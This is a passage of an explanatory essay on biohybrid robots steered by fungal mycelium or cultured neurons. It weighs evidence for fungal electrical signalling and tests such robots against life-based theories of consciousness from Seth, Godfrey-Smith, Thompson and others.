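Light striking an electrode can produce a voltage even without a fungus, so the researchers also exposed bare ceramic tubes to every stimulus and found no signal above the background noise. This is good evidence that the responses depended on the mycelium. However, the response to UVC faded within milliseconds, which is surprisingly fast for tissue whose spontaneous spikes last seconds or longer. Killed mycelium would be a stricter comparison than a bare tube, because it would still hold water and salts around the electrodes.

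The group also tested whether the signal indicated where a light was. They lit different sides of the tube, and a program identified the lit side correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. All four electrode channels responded at nearly the same moment, but the response was larger on the lit side. A robot could use this difference to steer away from a lamp, which it couldn't do with a single overall signal.

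In another test, the program had to work out whether a flash had lasted one, five or ten seconds. It was right in 96.8 percent of trials, but 91.3 percent of the trials used one-second flashes, so always guessing "one second" would have scored almost as well. Zeng and colleagues therefore also averaged the success rates for the three durations, which gave 79 percent, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

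Their devices recovered from mechanical damage within 72 hours and produced usable readings for more than 11 months, which is useful in a sensor. But the program that identifies the lit side does the same kind of job as the Cornell software, because it interprets activity that the mycelium would produce whether or not anyone recorded it.

### Are the spikes messages?

The mycelium would more plausibly count as a controller if fungi used electrical spikes to coordinate their own behaviour. Researchers first recorded such spikes in 1976, according to *Multiscalar electrical spiking in Schizophyllum commune*. Andrew Adamatzky, a computer scientist at the University of the West of England who builds computing devices from fungi, has proposed the boldest interpretation of them.

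Adamatzky (2022), in *Language of fungi derived from their electrical spiking activity*, used electrodes to record electrical spikes in four species of fungi. The spikes lasted from 1 to 21 hours, measured 0.03 to 2.1 millivolts, and often came in clusters. He treated each cluster as a "word" and found that the distribution of word lengths matched that of human languages. He also ranked the species by the complexity of their "sentences".

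This analysis starts by assuming that fungi use spikes to communicate, so it can't be evidence that they do. A match in word length is also easier to get than it sounds. Imagine spikes that occur completely at random, and a program that starts a new word whenever the gap between two spikes is longer than some limit. The average word length is then

average spikes per word = e^(limit / average gap)

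where e is about 2.72. If the limit equals the average gap, words contain 2.7 spikes on average. If it is one and a half times the average gap, they contain 4.5, which is close to the average number of letters in an English word, and if it is twice the average gap, they contain 7.4. Random noise can therefore produce words of a realistic average length if someone chooses a suitable limit.

The plant physiologist Michael Blatt, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum and colleagues argued in a 2024 critique (quoted at length in Language Log's *Mushroom language?*) that the patterns have none of the characteristics of language, and that the voltages probably came from noise and experimental artefacts. They compared the recordings with those of Cleve Backster, a polygraph expert who put electrodes in yogurt in the 1970s and mistook the fluctuations for communication between bacteria. Small vibrations or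 a drifting electrode could cause similar fluctuations in recordings from a fungus. Adamatzky was more cautious outside the paper, telling *The Independent* that it wasn't known whether the patterns were communication or an effect of growth, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

Recent experiments have made critics' doubts that the signals are biological less convincing, though whether the signals are a language is a separate question. Buffi, Giangaspero and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of electrical signals in fungal mycelia in response to external stimuli*, put their recording equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks outside electric fields. In earlier work without one, people walking past an incubator had affected the measurements. Signals from electrodes with the mould *Fusarium oxysporum* had about 17 times the power of signals from electrodes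 without it, and new frequencies appeared around the fourth day, when the researchers expected the fungal threads to have connected the electrodes.

Their attempt to confirm the result with poisons was less successful. The biocide cycloheximide cut the power by 74 percent, but with only three replicates the difference wasn't statistically significant. None of the other chemicals had a significant effect either, and in one case the solvent alone suppressed the signal.

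*Microelectrode array measurements of fungal mycelium reveal growth-associated electrical activity* (Ablonczy, Patranabish and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares many places in the same dish. The fungus *Ganoderma lucidum* grew across 59 tiny electrodes for about 160 hours, and the electrodes became active in the order in which the growing edge reached them. The spikes were typically 0.5 to 2 millivolts, compared with background noise of about 0.01 millivolts, and an array without fungus showed none. Damp air couldn't explain the spikes, since condensation was present before the fungus arrived.

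These results make it likely that at least some of the spikes come from the fungus, but they also support Adamatzky's own alternative explanation, that growth causes the patterns. A growing hypha takes in positive current at its tip and releases it further back, as protons, calcium and other ions cross its membrane. Fluctuations in this current could produce a spike at a nearby electrode without carrying a signal to the rest of the mycelium.

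Ablonczy and colleagues found that activity rose over several hours as the growing edge reached an electrode, then declined over the following days. They note that the Cornell group had recorded a similar rise and decline. A robot that uses such a signal might therefore slow down over several days because its mycelium had finished growing around the electrode, even if its surroundings had not changed.

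Some researchers still think the activity helps to coordinate a mycelium. *Electrical integrity and week-long oscillation in fungal mycelia* describes a wood-decay fungus that researchers monitored for over 100 days. Electrical activity near a piece of wood the fungus had found predicted later activity elsewhere, which might mean the discovery influenced the rest of the network. After 60 days this relationship disappeared, and an oscillation began near the wood, with each cycle lasting more than a week. Its function is unknown. *Directional Electrical Spiking, Bursting, and Information Propagation in Oyster Mycelium* (2026) reports bursts that reached different parts of a mycelium after delays of seconds to hours, and interprets them as slow coordination without a centre.

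The comparison with neurons is weak because fungal signals are much slower. *Propagation of electrical spike trains in substrates colonised by oyster fungi* reports electrical events in fungi on a scale of minutes to hours, not milliseconds. The Cornell paper's phrase "action potential–like" describes only the signal's shape, since the electrodes were outside the cells and couldn't record any single cell's membrane potential. Adamatzky, who reviewed the Cornell paper before publication, told Hunt that "no one knows for sure" how fungi produce these signals.

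### Could a mycelium have a mind?

Nicholas Money, a mycologist at Miami University in Ohio, argued in a 2021 essay for what he calls hyphal consciousness. His case rests on how hyphae behave rather than on electrical language. They detect ridges on a surface, grow around obstacles and seal themselves off when injured. Money regards this sensitivity as a form of consciousness that requires neither a brain nor human-like thoughts, and he sees human minds as a much more elaborate form of something widespread among living things.

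He can also point to evidence of memory. In 2020, Yu Fukasawa, Lynne Boddy and colleagues let a fungus grow out of one block of wood and find another. They then moved the original block to a fresh dish, where new growth tended to come from the side that had faced the other block. A past event had affected the fungus's later behaviour in a useful way, but a chemical or physical difference between the two sides of the block might explain this.

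The psychologist Arthur Reber and the cell biologist František Baluška go further and hold that every living cell is sentient. They argue that even the earliest cells had to distinguish what helped them from what harmed them, and that this required some primitive feeling. One advantage they see in this view is that they don't have to explain how experience suddenly appeared in animals whose ancestors had none. If they're right, each hypha has some experience of its own, but showing that a whole mycelium has a single mind would take a further argument.

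In a 2024 reply, several biologists, including two who co-wrote the fungal language critique, rejected the cellular theory for lack of evidence. Their objection is easiest to see in bacteria. *Escherichia coli* swims toward food by comparing the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier, which it stores as small chemical tags on its receptors. Biologists can explain this sensitivity and short memory without mentioning feelings.

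Reber could answer that biologists may one day explain human behaviour in terms of neurons too, but that this wouldn't show humans feel nothing. That seems right, so the bacterial example doesn't prove that cells lack experience. But the example does show why sensitivity and memory don't establish experience, since we would expect both whether or not the cell felt anything. Money's argument has a similar problem. If "consciousness" includes responsiveness by definition, then fungi are conscious, but we still don't know whether they experience anything.

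The robots add very little to this debate. If every cell is sentient, the king oyster's hyphae were sentient before Mishra connected them to a robot. If sentience requires more than being a cell, a starfish-shaped robot that speeds up under a lamp doesn't show that a fungus has it, because the light changed the fungus's voltage and a program changed the robot's gait in response.

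## What do life-based theories of consciousness require of a machine?

If being a living cell isn't enough for experience, perhaps experience depends on how living things keep themselves alive. The most developed theory of this kind is Seth's beast-machine theory, which holds that experience is rooted in the predictive regulation of a living body. Its main rival is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

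Seth's argument starts with ordinary perception and works down to the single cell. A biohybrid robot might fit some steps and not others, so each step is worth evaluating.

### Perception as a best guess

According to predictive processing, the family of theories Seth builds on, all perception is roughly the brain's best guess about what caused the signals from the senses. The brain predicts these signals, compares the prediction with what arrives, and uses the difference, called the prediction error, to correct the prediction until it settles on a guess. The guess depends partly on what is likely to be there. If you wake at night and see a dark shape in the corner of the bedroom, the light may fit a person about as well as a coat on a hook, but you see a coat because a coat is much more likely. Acting can also reduce the prediction error. If you expect to feel a cup in your hand and don't,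 you can keep reaching until you do.

Seth thinks these best guesses are what we consciously experience. He calls perception a "controlled hallucination" because the brain generates its content and uses signals from the senses only to correct it.

Brains could make predictions without experience consisting of them. Seth acknowledges that predictive processing doesn't settle whether the brain's best guesses make up what we perceive or are just a useful way to model it. Brains also make many predictions that we never notice, such as those that keep us balanced while we walk, so a theory of consciousness has to explain why only some predictions become experiences.

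### Predicting the body

The brain also receives signals from inside the body, including signals about heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry. Sensing the body's internal state is called interoception. Seth proposes that the brain interprets these signals by guessing their causes, as it does with light and sound, and he calls this interoceptive inference.

Its purpose is different, though. When you look at the dark shape, you want to know what it is. When your blood sugar falls, an accurate estimate of the level is little use unless something raises it again. Seth therefore suggests that the brain's expectations about the body work as targets, or set points. The brain "expects" a healthy level of blood sugar, and the body acts to make that expectation true. Sometimes the body adjusts its internal conditions before a need arises, which is called allostasis. For example, blood pressure rises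 briefly when you stand up, which prevents you from fainting.

Seth connects regulation to experience by comparing how different experiences feel. Vision presents objects in space, as we'd expect from predictions about what is out there, while emotions feel good or bad, as we'd expect from predictions that help keep a body within safe limits. He suggests that beneath both there may be a shapeless feeling of simply being alive, and that predictive perception may have first evolved because it helped animals stay alive.

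The match is suggestive, but a person's body keeps regulating blood pressure and temperature during dreamless sleep, when she presumably feels nothing. So regulation alone doesn't seem to produce experience, even in a living human. Seth can accept this, because he describes experience as combining signals from the body and the surroundings to guide actions that matter for survival. But it means we would have little reason to suspect that a robot has experiences just because it regulates one internal variable well.

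### A worked example

The arithmetic of interoceptive inference is simple enough to do by hand. Let *o* be a reading of blood sugar, *m* the brain's estimate of the true level, *p* the set point and *s* the amount of variation to expect. With constants dropped,

F = ½[(o − m)²/s² + (m − p)²/s²]

F is the variational free energy, here a sum of two squared prediction errors. One error is the gap between the reading and the estimate, and the other is the gap between the estimate and the set point. Dividing by s² gives an error more weight when the expected variation is small.

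Suppose the reading is 4 millimoles per litre, the set point is 5 and s is 0.5. The formula becomes F = 2[(4 − m)² + (m − 5)²], and the brain can choose the estimate:

| What happens | Reading (o) | Estimate (m) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate matches the reading | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The estimate matches the set point | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| The estimate lies halfway between them | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| The liver releases some sugar, and the estimate follows | 4.5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
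| The liver releases enough sugar | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Changing the estimate can't reduce F below 1, so the body has to act to reduce it further. If the brain always uses the best estimate, F equals (o − p)²/4s², which depends only on how far the reading is from the set point. Acting to reduce F therefore regulates blood sugar by bringing it back to 5 and keeping it there.

F would also fall to 0 if the set point dropped to 4. An animal that lowered its set point whenever its blood sugar fell would keep F low while it starved. So the set point has to stay roughly fixed, and the formula doesn't explain why it is 5. In an animal, the reason is that cells stop working properly when blood sugar is too low or too high, and evolution has favoured bodies that avoid this.

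In a thermostat, the explanation for the setting is that somebody turned a dial. A thermostat-like device might have a reading of 18 degrees, a setting of 20 and an s of 1. Its best estimate would then be 19 and F would be 1, and it would run the heater until the reading reached 20 and F reached 0. The device satisfies the same formula as the blood-sugar system, but it isn't alive and doesn't need the room to be warm to keep working.

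The biochemist Nick Lane's account of feeling would separate a cell from the thermostat. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a bacterium's metabolism maintains an electrical charge across its cell membrane, which contains thousands of proteins. When the cell runs short of energy, the charge and the proteins change all over the cell at once. The shortage itself alters the whole organism, whereas the thermostat's circuits are in the same condition whether the room is warm or cold. A machine that only calculated the right response from sensor readings would lack what Lane regards as the evolutionary basis of feeling.

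That physical difference is real, but *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) reasonably points out that a physical difference doesn't by itself show that biology is necessary. A different process might perform a similar function. Lane's account would need an independent reason to think that feeling depends on the membrane and not on the function.

### Self-maintenance down to the cell

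A thermostat regulates temperature but doesn't have to maintain itself. Seth sees this as the deepest difference between machines and organisms, because even a single neuron is constantly maintaining itself. He cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), who found that some spikes may protect neurons from a build-up of reactive oxygen species, which are damaging chemicals. If so, a spike can help keep a neuron alive as well as carry a signal, and we can't neatly separate the neuron's computation from its self-maintenance. The same may be true in a culture that steers a robot. A decoder that counts spikes would turn the protective ones into wheel movements along with the rest.

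The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis for a system's continual production of its own parts and boundary. A cell takes in nutrients and uses them to build proteins and fats. Some of these form the membrane, which contains the reactions that build more of them. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but doesn't make itself.

Living things are also precarious, meaning that they fall apart unless their own activity sustains them. A factory stays intact when it closes for a weekend, but a cell that stopped its chemistry for that long would die, apart from special cases such as frozen cells and dormant spores. A candle flame is also precarious, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't build a boundary or replace worn-out parts.

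Precariousness is important to these theories because it gives an organism something to lose. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes organisms as "invested" in their own continued existence, an idea it connects with the philosopher Evan Thompson. Unlike a rat's broken leg, a broken wheel on the hybrot was a problem for Potter's group and not for the hybrot itself.

But autopoiesis can't be what distinguishes conscious from unconscious tissue. Liver cells make their own parts and die if they stop, just as neurons do, and few people think a liver has experiences. Consciousness might still require cellular self-production.

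### The free energy principle

Seth connects perception and self-production through the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The principle starts from the observation that an organism can survive in only a few of the states it could be in. For example, a human body temperature of 37°C is common, while one of 45°C is very rare and usually fatal. A rare state has high surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability and has nothing to do with feeling surprised.

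An organism cannot directly measure surprisal, but free energy is never lower than surprisal and depends only on sensory signals and the organism's own predictions. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprisal low. In the blood-sugar example, a reading of 4 has a surprisal of 1, ignoring the dropped constants, and this is the lowest free energy the brain could reach without acting. An organism that keeps its free energy low tends to stay in its normal states, which are mostly states in which it survives.

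Metabolism also involves free energy, in the thermodynamic sense of energy available to do work. More boldly, Seth suggests that minimizing free energy in metabolism and in perception may be, in some physical sense, the same thing. If he's right, a brain's predictions continue something its cells are already doing, and a computer program that makes the same predictions would only simulate that process.

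The link between thermodynamic and variational free energy is the weakest part of the case. Thermodynamic free energy is an amount of energy, measured in joules, while variational free energy is a number calculated from probabilities. Seth links them partly through Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Prediction therefore uses energy, but this is also true in a laptop, and the principle gives no reason to think that prediction requires a metabolism.

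The principle also has a looser idea of a boundary than autopoiesis does. Its boundary is a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary made up of variables through which the inside and outside of a system influence each other. A cell has to build its membrane, whereas a researcher can draw a Markov blanket in a model of something that builds nothing. Seth acknowledges that people still dispute the principle's larger claims and its relation to autopoiesis. *Steam-engine naturalism*, a commentary on his article, objects to a biological naturalism built on these ideas.

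### Godfrey-Smith's spider

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees with Seth that biology matters but thinks the free energy principle is the wrong way to show it. He accepts that prediction may explain much about perception in complex animals, but he objects to treating action as a way of making sensory signals more predictable.

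One of Godfrey-Smith's examples is the male funnel-web spider, which spends most of its life in a den catching passing prey. Staying there is safe and predictable, but no female will come to the den, so a male must risk leaving to reproduce. Seth had answered a similar objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same, and that the spider already maintains homeostasis well in its den.

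Corals are a different kind of case for him. They release eggs and sperm into the sea in response to cues in their surroundings, and the release works only if other corals do it at the same time. A coral never finds out whether it timed the release well, so good timing can't make its later sensations more predictable.

A defender of the free energy principle could say that the spider has an inborn expectation of mating, which staying at home would violate. But if we can explain any behaviour by adding a suitable expectation, we can't use the principle to predict which behaviour will occur. The blood-sugar formula had the same problem, since it works equally well for any value of the set point *p*.

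Godfrey-Smith bases his own case for biology on what brains are made of. He argues that silicon replacements for neurons would differ from them in metabolism, electrical fields and fine timing, and that these differences would change how the brain worked and how the person behaved. He isn't claiming that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, while only one was conscious. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he describes how early AI led people to see computation, instead of life, as the link between mind and matter.

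His view is easier for a biohybrid robot to satisfy in one respect, because the robot wouldn't need to predict its internal state. But it is also harder, because living neurons would matter for the distinctive things they do in an animal's brain, and a neuron culture that steers a robot might do very few of them.

### Thompson and sense-making

Thompson's enactive view, set out in *Mind in Life* (2007), starts with self-production and does not particularly depend on prediction. A standard example is a bacterium that swims toward sugar. Sugar is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. By keeping itself alive, the bacterium makes some things in its surroundings good for it and others bad. Enactivists call this sense-making and regard it as the simplest form of mind.

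It's less clear how sense-making relates to experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) overstates Thompson's view by attributing to him the claim that self-production implies consciousness. In *Mind in Life*, he thought it unlikely that self-production alone gives an organism a first-person point of view, and suggested that such a point of view requires a nervous system. In a 2022 article, he took seriously the possibility that all life is sentient but left the question open.

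On the enactive view, the relation between a biohybrid robot's living and artificial parts is especially important. Neurons in a dish produce themselves and use sugar as food. An obstacle in the robot's path is good or bad for them only if hitting it affects whether they live. An enactivist could therefore say that the cells make sense of the fluid around them but not of the arena the robot moves in.

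### Only living things, or all living things?

Seth claims that only living things are conscious. People often confuse this with biopsychism, the claim that all living things are conscious, but life could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient.

*Living and Experiencing Response to Commentaries* names William Miller and Anne Sophie Meincke as biopsychists, along with Reber and Baluška, who argue that every cell is sentient. A statement of the cellular version, quoted in *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness*, describes consciousness as a "cell-based phenomenon" at every scale. Supporters of this version use it to argue that AI can't be conscious. But if they are right, every biohybrid robot contains conscious cells, even a robot that only flaps a fin.

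On Seth's view, living neurons remove only one reason for ruling out consciousness in a robot. He doesn't try to say what separates conscious organisms from other organisms, except to suggest that some forms of life may not need to combine many kinds of signal to survive.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of Seth's position, which differ in why life is necessary for consciousness. In the weak form, consciousness depends on interoceptive inference in the service of allostasis, an organization only living systems can have. A living culture of neurons therefore wouldn't be conscious unless it did this kind of regulation. In the strong form, consciousness is more directly connected with metabolism and self-production, so the life of the cells themselves matters more, though this still doesn't imply that every living cell is conscious.

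### Are these properties unique to life?

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner sympathizes with Seth's project but doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI. Some computer chips work continuously in time, as neurons do, and robots already have bodies. Researchers are developing "mortal" computation, in which a program can't be separated from the hardware that runs it. Kleiner adds that if self-maintenance was useful in evolution, it may also be useful to engineers.

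He thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they base their theory on properties like these, they may soon have to count some machines as living. But the theory is hard to take seriously if they keep switching to whichever properties machines don't yet have.

Seth could accept the first of these results. He says that life needn't be based on carbon and artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more life-like. If somebody built a machine that really produced and maintained itself, he could call it alive in the relevant sense. Kleiner can point to existing technology for prediction, continuous timing and robot bodies, but he suggests only that engineers might find self-maintenance useful later. His objection is therefore strongest against the predictive part of Seth's theory and weakest against the part about autopoiesis.

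*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) considers a cruder version of the objection, that a data centre already has a metabolism because it uses energy. It replies that an organism's activity builds and preserves the organism, whereas a data centre's hardware doesn't depend on the survival of any program it runs. The same reasoning counts against some biohybrid robots, because their neurons would survive if someone deleted the steering program.

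Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism as the claim that no single mathematical description captures what makes every conscious organism conscious. He reasons that engineers need a formal description of whatever they build, so a machine's design would not make it conscious. This argument works less well for biohybrid robots, because engineers specify the frame, the electrodes and the program, but a culture's connections grow by themselves and nobody has a full description of them. Kleiner's definition therefore doesn't clearly exclude such a robot. Because it is negative, it also doesn't specify what to look for in one.

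Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two forms and finds both possible but unproven. According to one, consciousness requires living material because it makes possible some important ability that ordinary computers could never have. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody has identified this ability. The leading scientific candidates, such as sharing information widely within a system or monitoring one's own mental states, look like things a computer could do. Biohybrid robots provide little evidence of such an ability, because a few lines of code could do most of what their neurons have done so far.

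In the other form, a computer could do everything a frog does and still lack experience, because consciousness depends on fine-grained processes in living matter. Schwitzgebel doubts this for two reasons. First, he and Jeremy Pober argue that intelligent aliens have probably evolved in many different materials, and that it would be strange if only beings made like us were conscious. A biological naturalist therefore has to explain which materials are suitable and why, though the argument doesn't prove that silicon is one of them. Second, on this view consciousness would make little difference to what a creature can do, which is odd for something we normally consider a central part of psychology.

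If consciousness depends on fine-grained processes, a biohybrid robot is a better candidate than a laptop, because cultured neurons may well have some of those processes. But we couldn't tell from the robot's behaviour whether it was conscious, since an electronic copy could behave the same way and feel nothing.

*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material, along with other unusual forms of embodiment, make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Hybrids do make it hard to draw a sharp line between organisms and machines, but that doesn't mean there is no difference between the two.

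Seth's article has appeared with 50 commentaries and his response to them. The response's title, *The Stuff Matters: Consciousness, computation, and biology*, suggests that he still thinks the material is important.

### Five conditions

These theories disagree about the role of prediction and about how simple an organism can be and still have a mind, but together they suggest five questions to ask about a biohybrid robot. The questions below are inferences from the theories, and none of these writers proposed them as a test for robots.

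| Condition | What to ask about a robot | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Living material in the relevant parts | Are the parts that might support experience alive, or only the parts that pull and push? | Seth; Godfrey-Smith |
| Self-production | Does the system make and replace its own parts and boundary? | Thompson; Seth, in the stronger form of his view |
| Survival that depends on the system's own behaviour | Does anything the robot does affect whether it stays alive? | Thompson; *From Maps to Metabolism* |
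| A controller that senses and regulates the body's internal state | Does the living controller receive signals about its body's condition and act to correct it? | Seth |
| Integration of those signals with perception and action | Does the body's condition change how the robot responds to its surroundings? | Seth; Godfrey-Smith, in part, because he puts action at the centre of animal life |

A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A robot with living muscle and a computer for a controller contains living material, but perhaps not where the theories require it. A glucose sensor and insulin pump together sense and regulate a person's internal state, but they aren't alive. A hungry rat meets the last condition when it crosses an open floor that it would avoid after a meal.

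The requirement that a machine's survival depend on its behaviour is the hardest to state fairly. A paralysed patient with a ventilator and a feeding tube can be fully conscious although nothing she does keeps her alive. A defender of the requirement might reply that her body still repairs itself and regulates its own chemistry, or that she belongs to a kind of organism that normally stays alive by acting. Both replies are reasonable, but the first makes the requirement much more like self-production, and the second would be hard to apply to a robot that is the only one of its kind. A robot's dependence on a pump is therefore not enough to show that it lacks something all conscious beings have.

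None of these theorists claims that the five conditions together are sufficient for experience. A garden snail seems to meet all of them. It is made of living cells that replace their own parts, it starves if it doesn't find food, and its nervous system combines hunger signals with the smell of lettuce. Scientists and philosophers still disagree about whether snails have experiences.

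## Do existing biohybrid robots keep themselves going?

When the hybrot drove badly, its neurons came to no harm, unlike a snail that fails to find food. They were in an incubator, and people fed them on a schedule that didn't depend on where the robot went. Knowing how much work it takes to keep tissue alive outside a body, and who does that work, helps us judge whether any other biohybrid robot does more to keep itself alive.

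### What cultured neurons need

*How to Culture, Record and Stimulate Neuronal Networks on Micro-electrode Arrays (MEAs)* (Hales, Rolston and Potter, 2010) describes the routine that Potter's laboratory developed over more than ten years. An incubator keeps the dish at 35 to 37°C in air that contains 5 percent carbon dioxide and 9 percent oxygen. The carbon dioxide dissolves in the culture fluid and keeps its acidity steady. The oxygen level is less than half that of ordinary air, which reduces oxidative damage to the cells.

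About twice a week, a person feeds the cells by replacing half of the fluid, which also removes some of the waste. The other half stays because it contains growth factors that the cells have released. The fluid turns from red to yellow as it becomes more acidic, which can mean that waste has built up or that bacteria have got in. The person then replaces all of it.

A culture has very little defence against infection, so people also have to keep microbes out. They open the dish only in a cabinet with a flow of clean air. The rest of the time, the dish has a lid with a thin membrane that lets oxygen and carbon dioxide through. According to *Long-Term Activity-Dependent Plasticity of Action Potential Propagation Delay and Amplitude*, the membrane is relatively impermeable to bacteria, fungi and water vapour.

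When water evaporates, the salt stays behind, and neurons don't tolerate very salty fluid. Potter and Demarse (2001), in *A new approach to neural cell culture for long-term studies*, reported that neurons in conventional cultures seldom survived more than two months, and they considered evaporation a large and underappreciated cause. With the sealed lid, cultures can live for over a year.

The lid slows evaporation but doesn't stop it. In *A Water Compartment Cell Culture Lid Enables Stable Longitudinal Recording*, Maurer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) say that evaporation spoils the fluid in sparse cultures faster than the cells' waste does. They report losses of 0.8 to 2.5 microlitres an hour in an incubator. At the higher rate, a dish with one millilitre of fluid would lose a fifth of its water in 80 hours, roughly the time between feedings. Its salt would then be 25 percent too concentrated,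 and still 12.5 percent too concentrated after half of the remaining fluid was replaced. In *Altered Network Communication Following a Neuroprotective Drug Treatment*, the laboratory compensated for evaporation by adding sterile water to every culture every day.

Maurer and colleagues instead built a lid with its own layer of water, which stops the culture fluid from evaporating. They recorded one mature culture under this lid for twelve days and then moved it to a standard incubator with a commercial lid. Its activity changed within hours and stopped within about eight days. This was a single culture, so the move may not have been the only cause.

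Two other cultures ran under the new lid for 35 days with one partial feeding. Their firing declined after they were about three weeks old and slowly recovered after the researchers replaced half of the fluid. The cells may have been short of nutrients, although glucose had fallen by only 20 percent in two weeks. The neurons depended on people to supply whatever they lacked, and somebody had to refill the water in even the improved lid at least every ten days.

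### What muscle and mycelium need

Cultured mammalian muscle needs much the same warmth, sterile fluid and regular feeding. The robot that swam with two frog muscles had antibiotics in the solution around them and worked for 42 hours before its speed fell below three-quarters of its maximum. Herr and Dennis treat it as a principle of their field that a machine's artificial parts should help maintain its living ones.

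The signals that make muscle contract can also damage it. *Bioprinting-Enabled Customization of Biohybrid Actuators* suggests using pulses whose positive and negative phases cancel out, which may reduce unwanted reactions between electrode and tissue. Tetsuka and Hirano say that robots with wireless electrical stimulation typically work for days to weeks. They describe most biohybrid robots as experiments that run in culture conditions and aren't ready to operate on their own elsewhere.

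Mycelium is easier to look after. Mishra avoided complicated culture procedures so that other engineers could use the method, and he told Dezeen that it might be possible to sustain mycelium for years. Webster-Wood, who wasn't involved in the work, told Ferrari that the right conditions seem easier to provide in a robot for mycelium than for mouse muscle.

But mycelium can dry out. *Electrical response of fungi to changing moisture content* says that dehydration stops all biological activity in fungal materials. In *Reactive fungal wearable* (2020), researchers dressed a mannequin in living fungal fabric and covered it with a plastic sheet to hold the moisture in. Ablonczy and colleagues taped their recording chamber shut with a millilitre of water inside, which kept the humidity above 92 percent. Mycelium can also become contaminated, particularly when researchers push electrodes into it,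 according to Tech Briefs.

The published lifespans are hard to compare because they measure different things:

| Living part | Documented life | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in conventional cultures | Seldom more than two months | Survival of the cells |
| Neurons under Potter's sealed lid | More than a year | Survival of the cells |
| Frog muscle in the 2004 swimmer | 42 hours | Time until the robot slowed by a quarter |
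| Mouse muscle and neurons in the crawler | More than two weeks | Time the robots kept working |
| Human heart muscle in the fish | 108 days | Time the fish remained active |
| Mycelium at Cornell | More than a month | Survival without new nutrients |
| Mycelium in the Purdue sensor | More than 11 months | Time it gave usable readings |

Tissue can also stay alive after it stops being useful to a robot. A mycelium's electrical activity around an electrode fades once the growing edge has passed, and heart muscle can keep beating after it stops responding to signals from neurons.

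### Two tests

People and equipment do nearly all the work of keeping these robots going. A robot might still contribute something. To find out, we can ask whether behaving badly physically harms the robot's tissue, and whether the robot can do anything when the tissue runs short of energy.

For the hybrot, the answer to both questions is no. Collisions didn't change its neurons' temperature or food supply, and no route around the pen would have brought them more sugar. The same is true of the other robots steered by neurons in a dish, and of DishBrain, where the cells didn't get less food when they missed the ball.

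The Genoa robot sent its neurons faster pulses near obstacles, so bad driving could have harmed them, but the researchers capped the pulse rate to prevent this. Hales and colleagues warn that jarring a dish can detach the culture from its surface, so a culture that rode on its robot could die in a crash. Keeping the culture in an incubator removes that danger.

The answers are more complicated when the tissue travels with the robot. The crawler carried its muscle and neurons through nutrient fluid, but the fluid was much the same everywhere in the dish, so where the robot went made little difference to the cells. The fish had the same kind of food supply, although swimming seems to have been good for its muscle.

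The fungal starfish had what Abrams calls "a flat mycelia-filled dish for a head", so the fungus was exposed to whatever conditions the robot moved into. Strong ultraviolet light or dry air could damage the mycelium, so a robot that stayed under a lamp might harm its own controller. But the robot couldn't respond usefully to a shortage of energy. Fungi produce a baseline current as they digest sugar, so a starving mycelium might well produce a weaker signal and slow the robot, but slowing down wouldn't get it any more sugar.

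The six-legged robot that Tsuda and colleagues connected to a slime mould does better on the first test, because moving towards a dark corner protected the cell from some light. But it still had no way to find food.

If the answer to both questions is no, a robot's behaviour and its tissue's survival don't affect each other. The hybrot's neurons would survive a week with the robot unplugged if someone kept feeding the culture, and they would die without feeding however well the robot drove. Each living neuron regulates itself, but it would do that even with no robot attached.

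### Five machines and five conditions

The two tests mainly concern survival. The table below applies all five conditions from the life-based theories to five of the machines. The entries are inferences from published descriptions, and the theorists haven't assessed these robots.

| Machine | Living material in the relevant parts | Self-production | Survival depends on behaviour | Living controller senses and regulates the body | Body's condition affects perception and action |
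|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrot | Yes: neurons produced the steering signal | In the cells only: people built the rest | No: the neurons stayed in an incubator | No: the pulses conveyed distances in the pen | No: no signals about a body reached the neurons |
| DishBrain | Yes: neurons moved the paddle | In the cells only: the game and the array were artificial | No: missing the ball cost no food | No: the pulses conveyed the ball's position and each hit or miss | No: no signals about a body reached the neurons |
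| Biohybrid fish | Partly: it has living muscle but no neurons | In the cells only: gelatin, paper and plastic can't renew themselves | Partly: swimming seems to help the muscle but brings no food | Very little: stretching sets the rhythm, not the fuel supply | No: it can't detect food or obstacles |
| Neuromuscular crawler | Yes: neurons drive the muscle, though lamps usually trigger them | In the cells only: the frame and lamps were artificial | No for food; not tested for exercise | Not tested: it has no sensor for the muscle's condition, but the muscle might affect the neurons chemically | No: it has no sensors for its surroundings |
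| Fungal robot | Disputed: mycelium is alive but has no neurons | In the mycelium only: it can grow and repair itself, but wheels and valves can't | Not tested: light or dry air could harm the mycelium on board | Not tested: sugar use affects the signal, but perhaps not in a way that corrects a shortage | Not tested: this would require comparing fed and starved mycelium |

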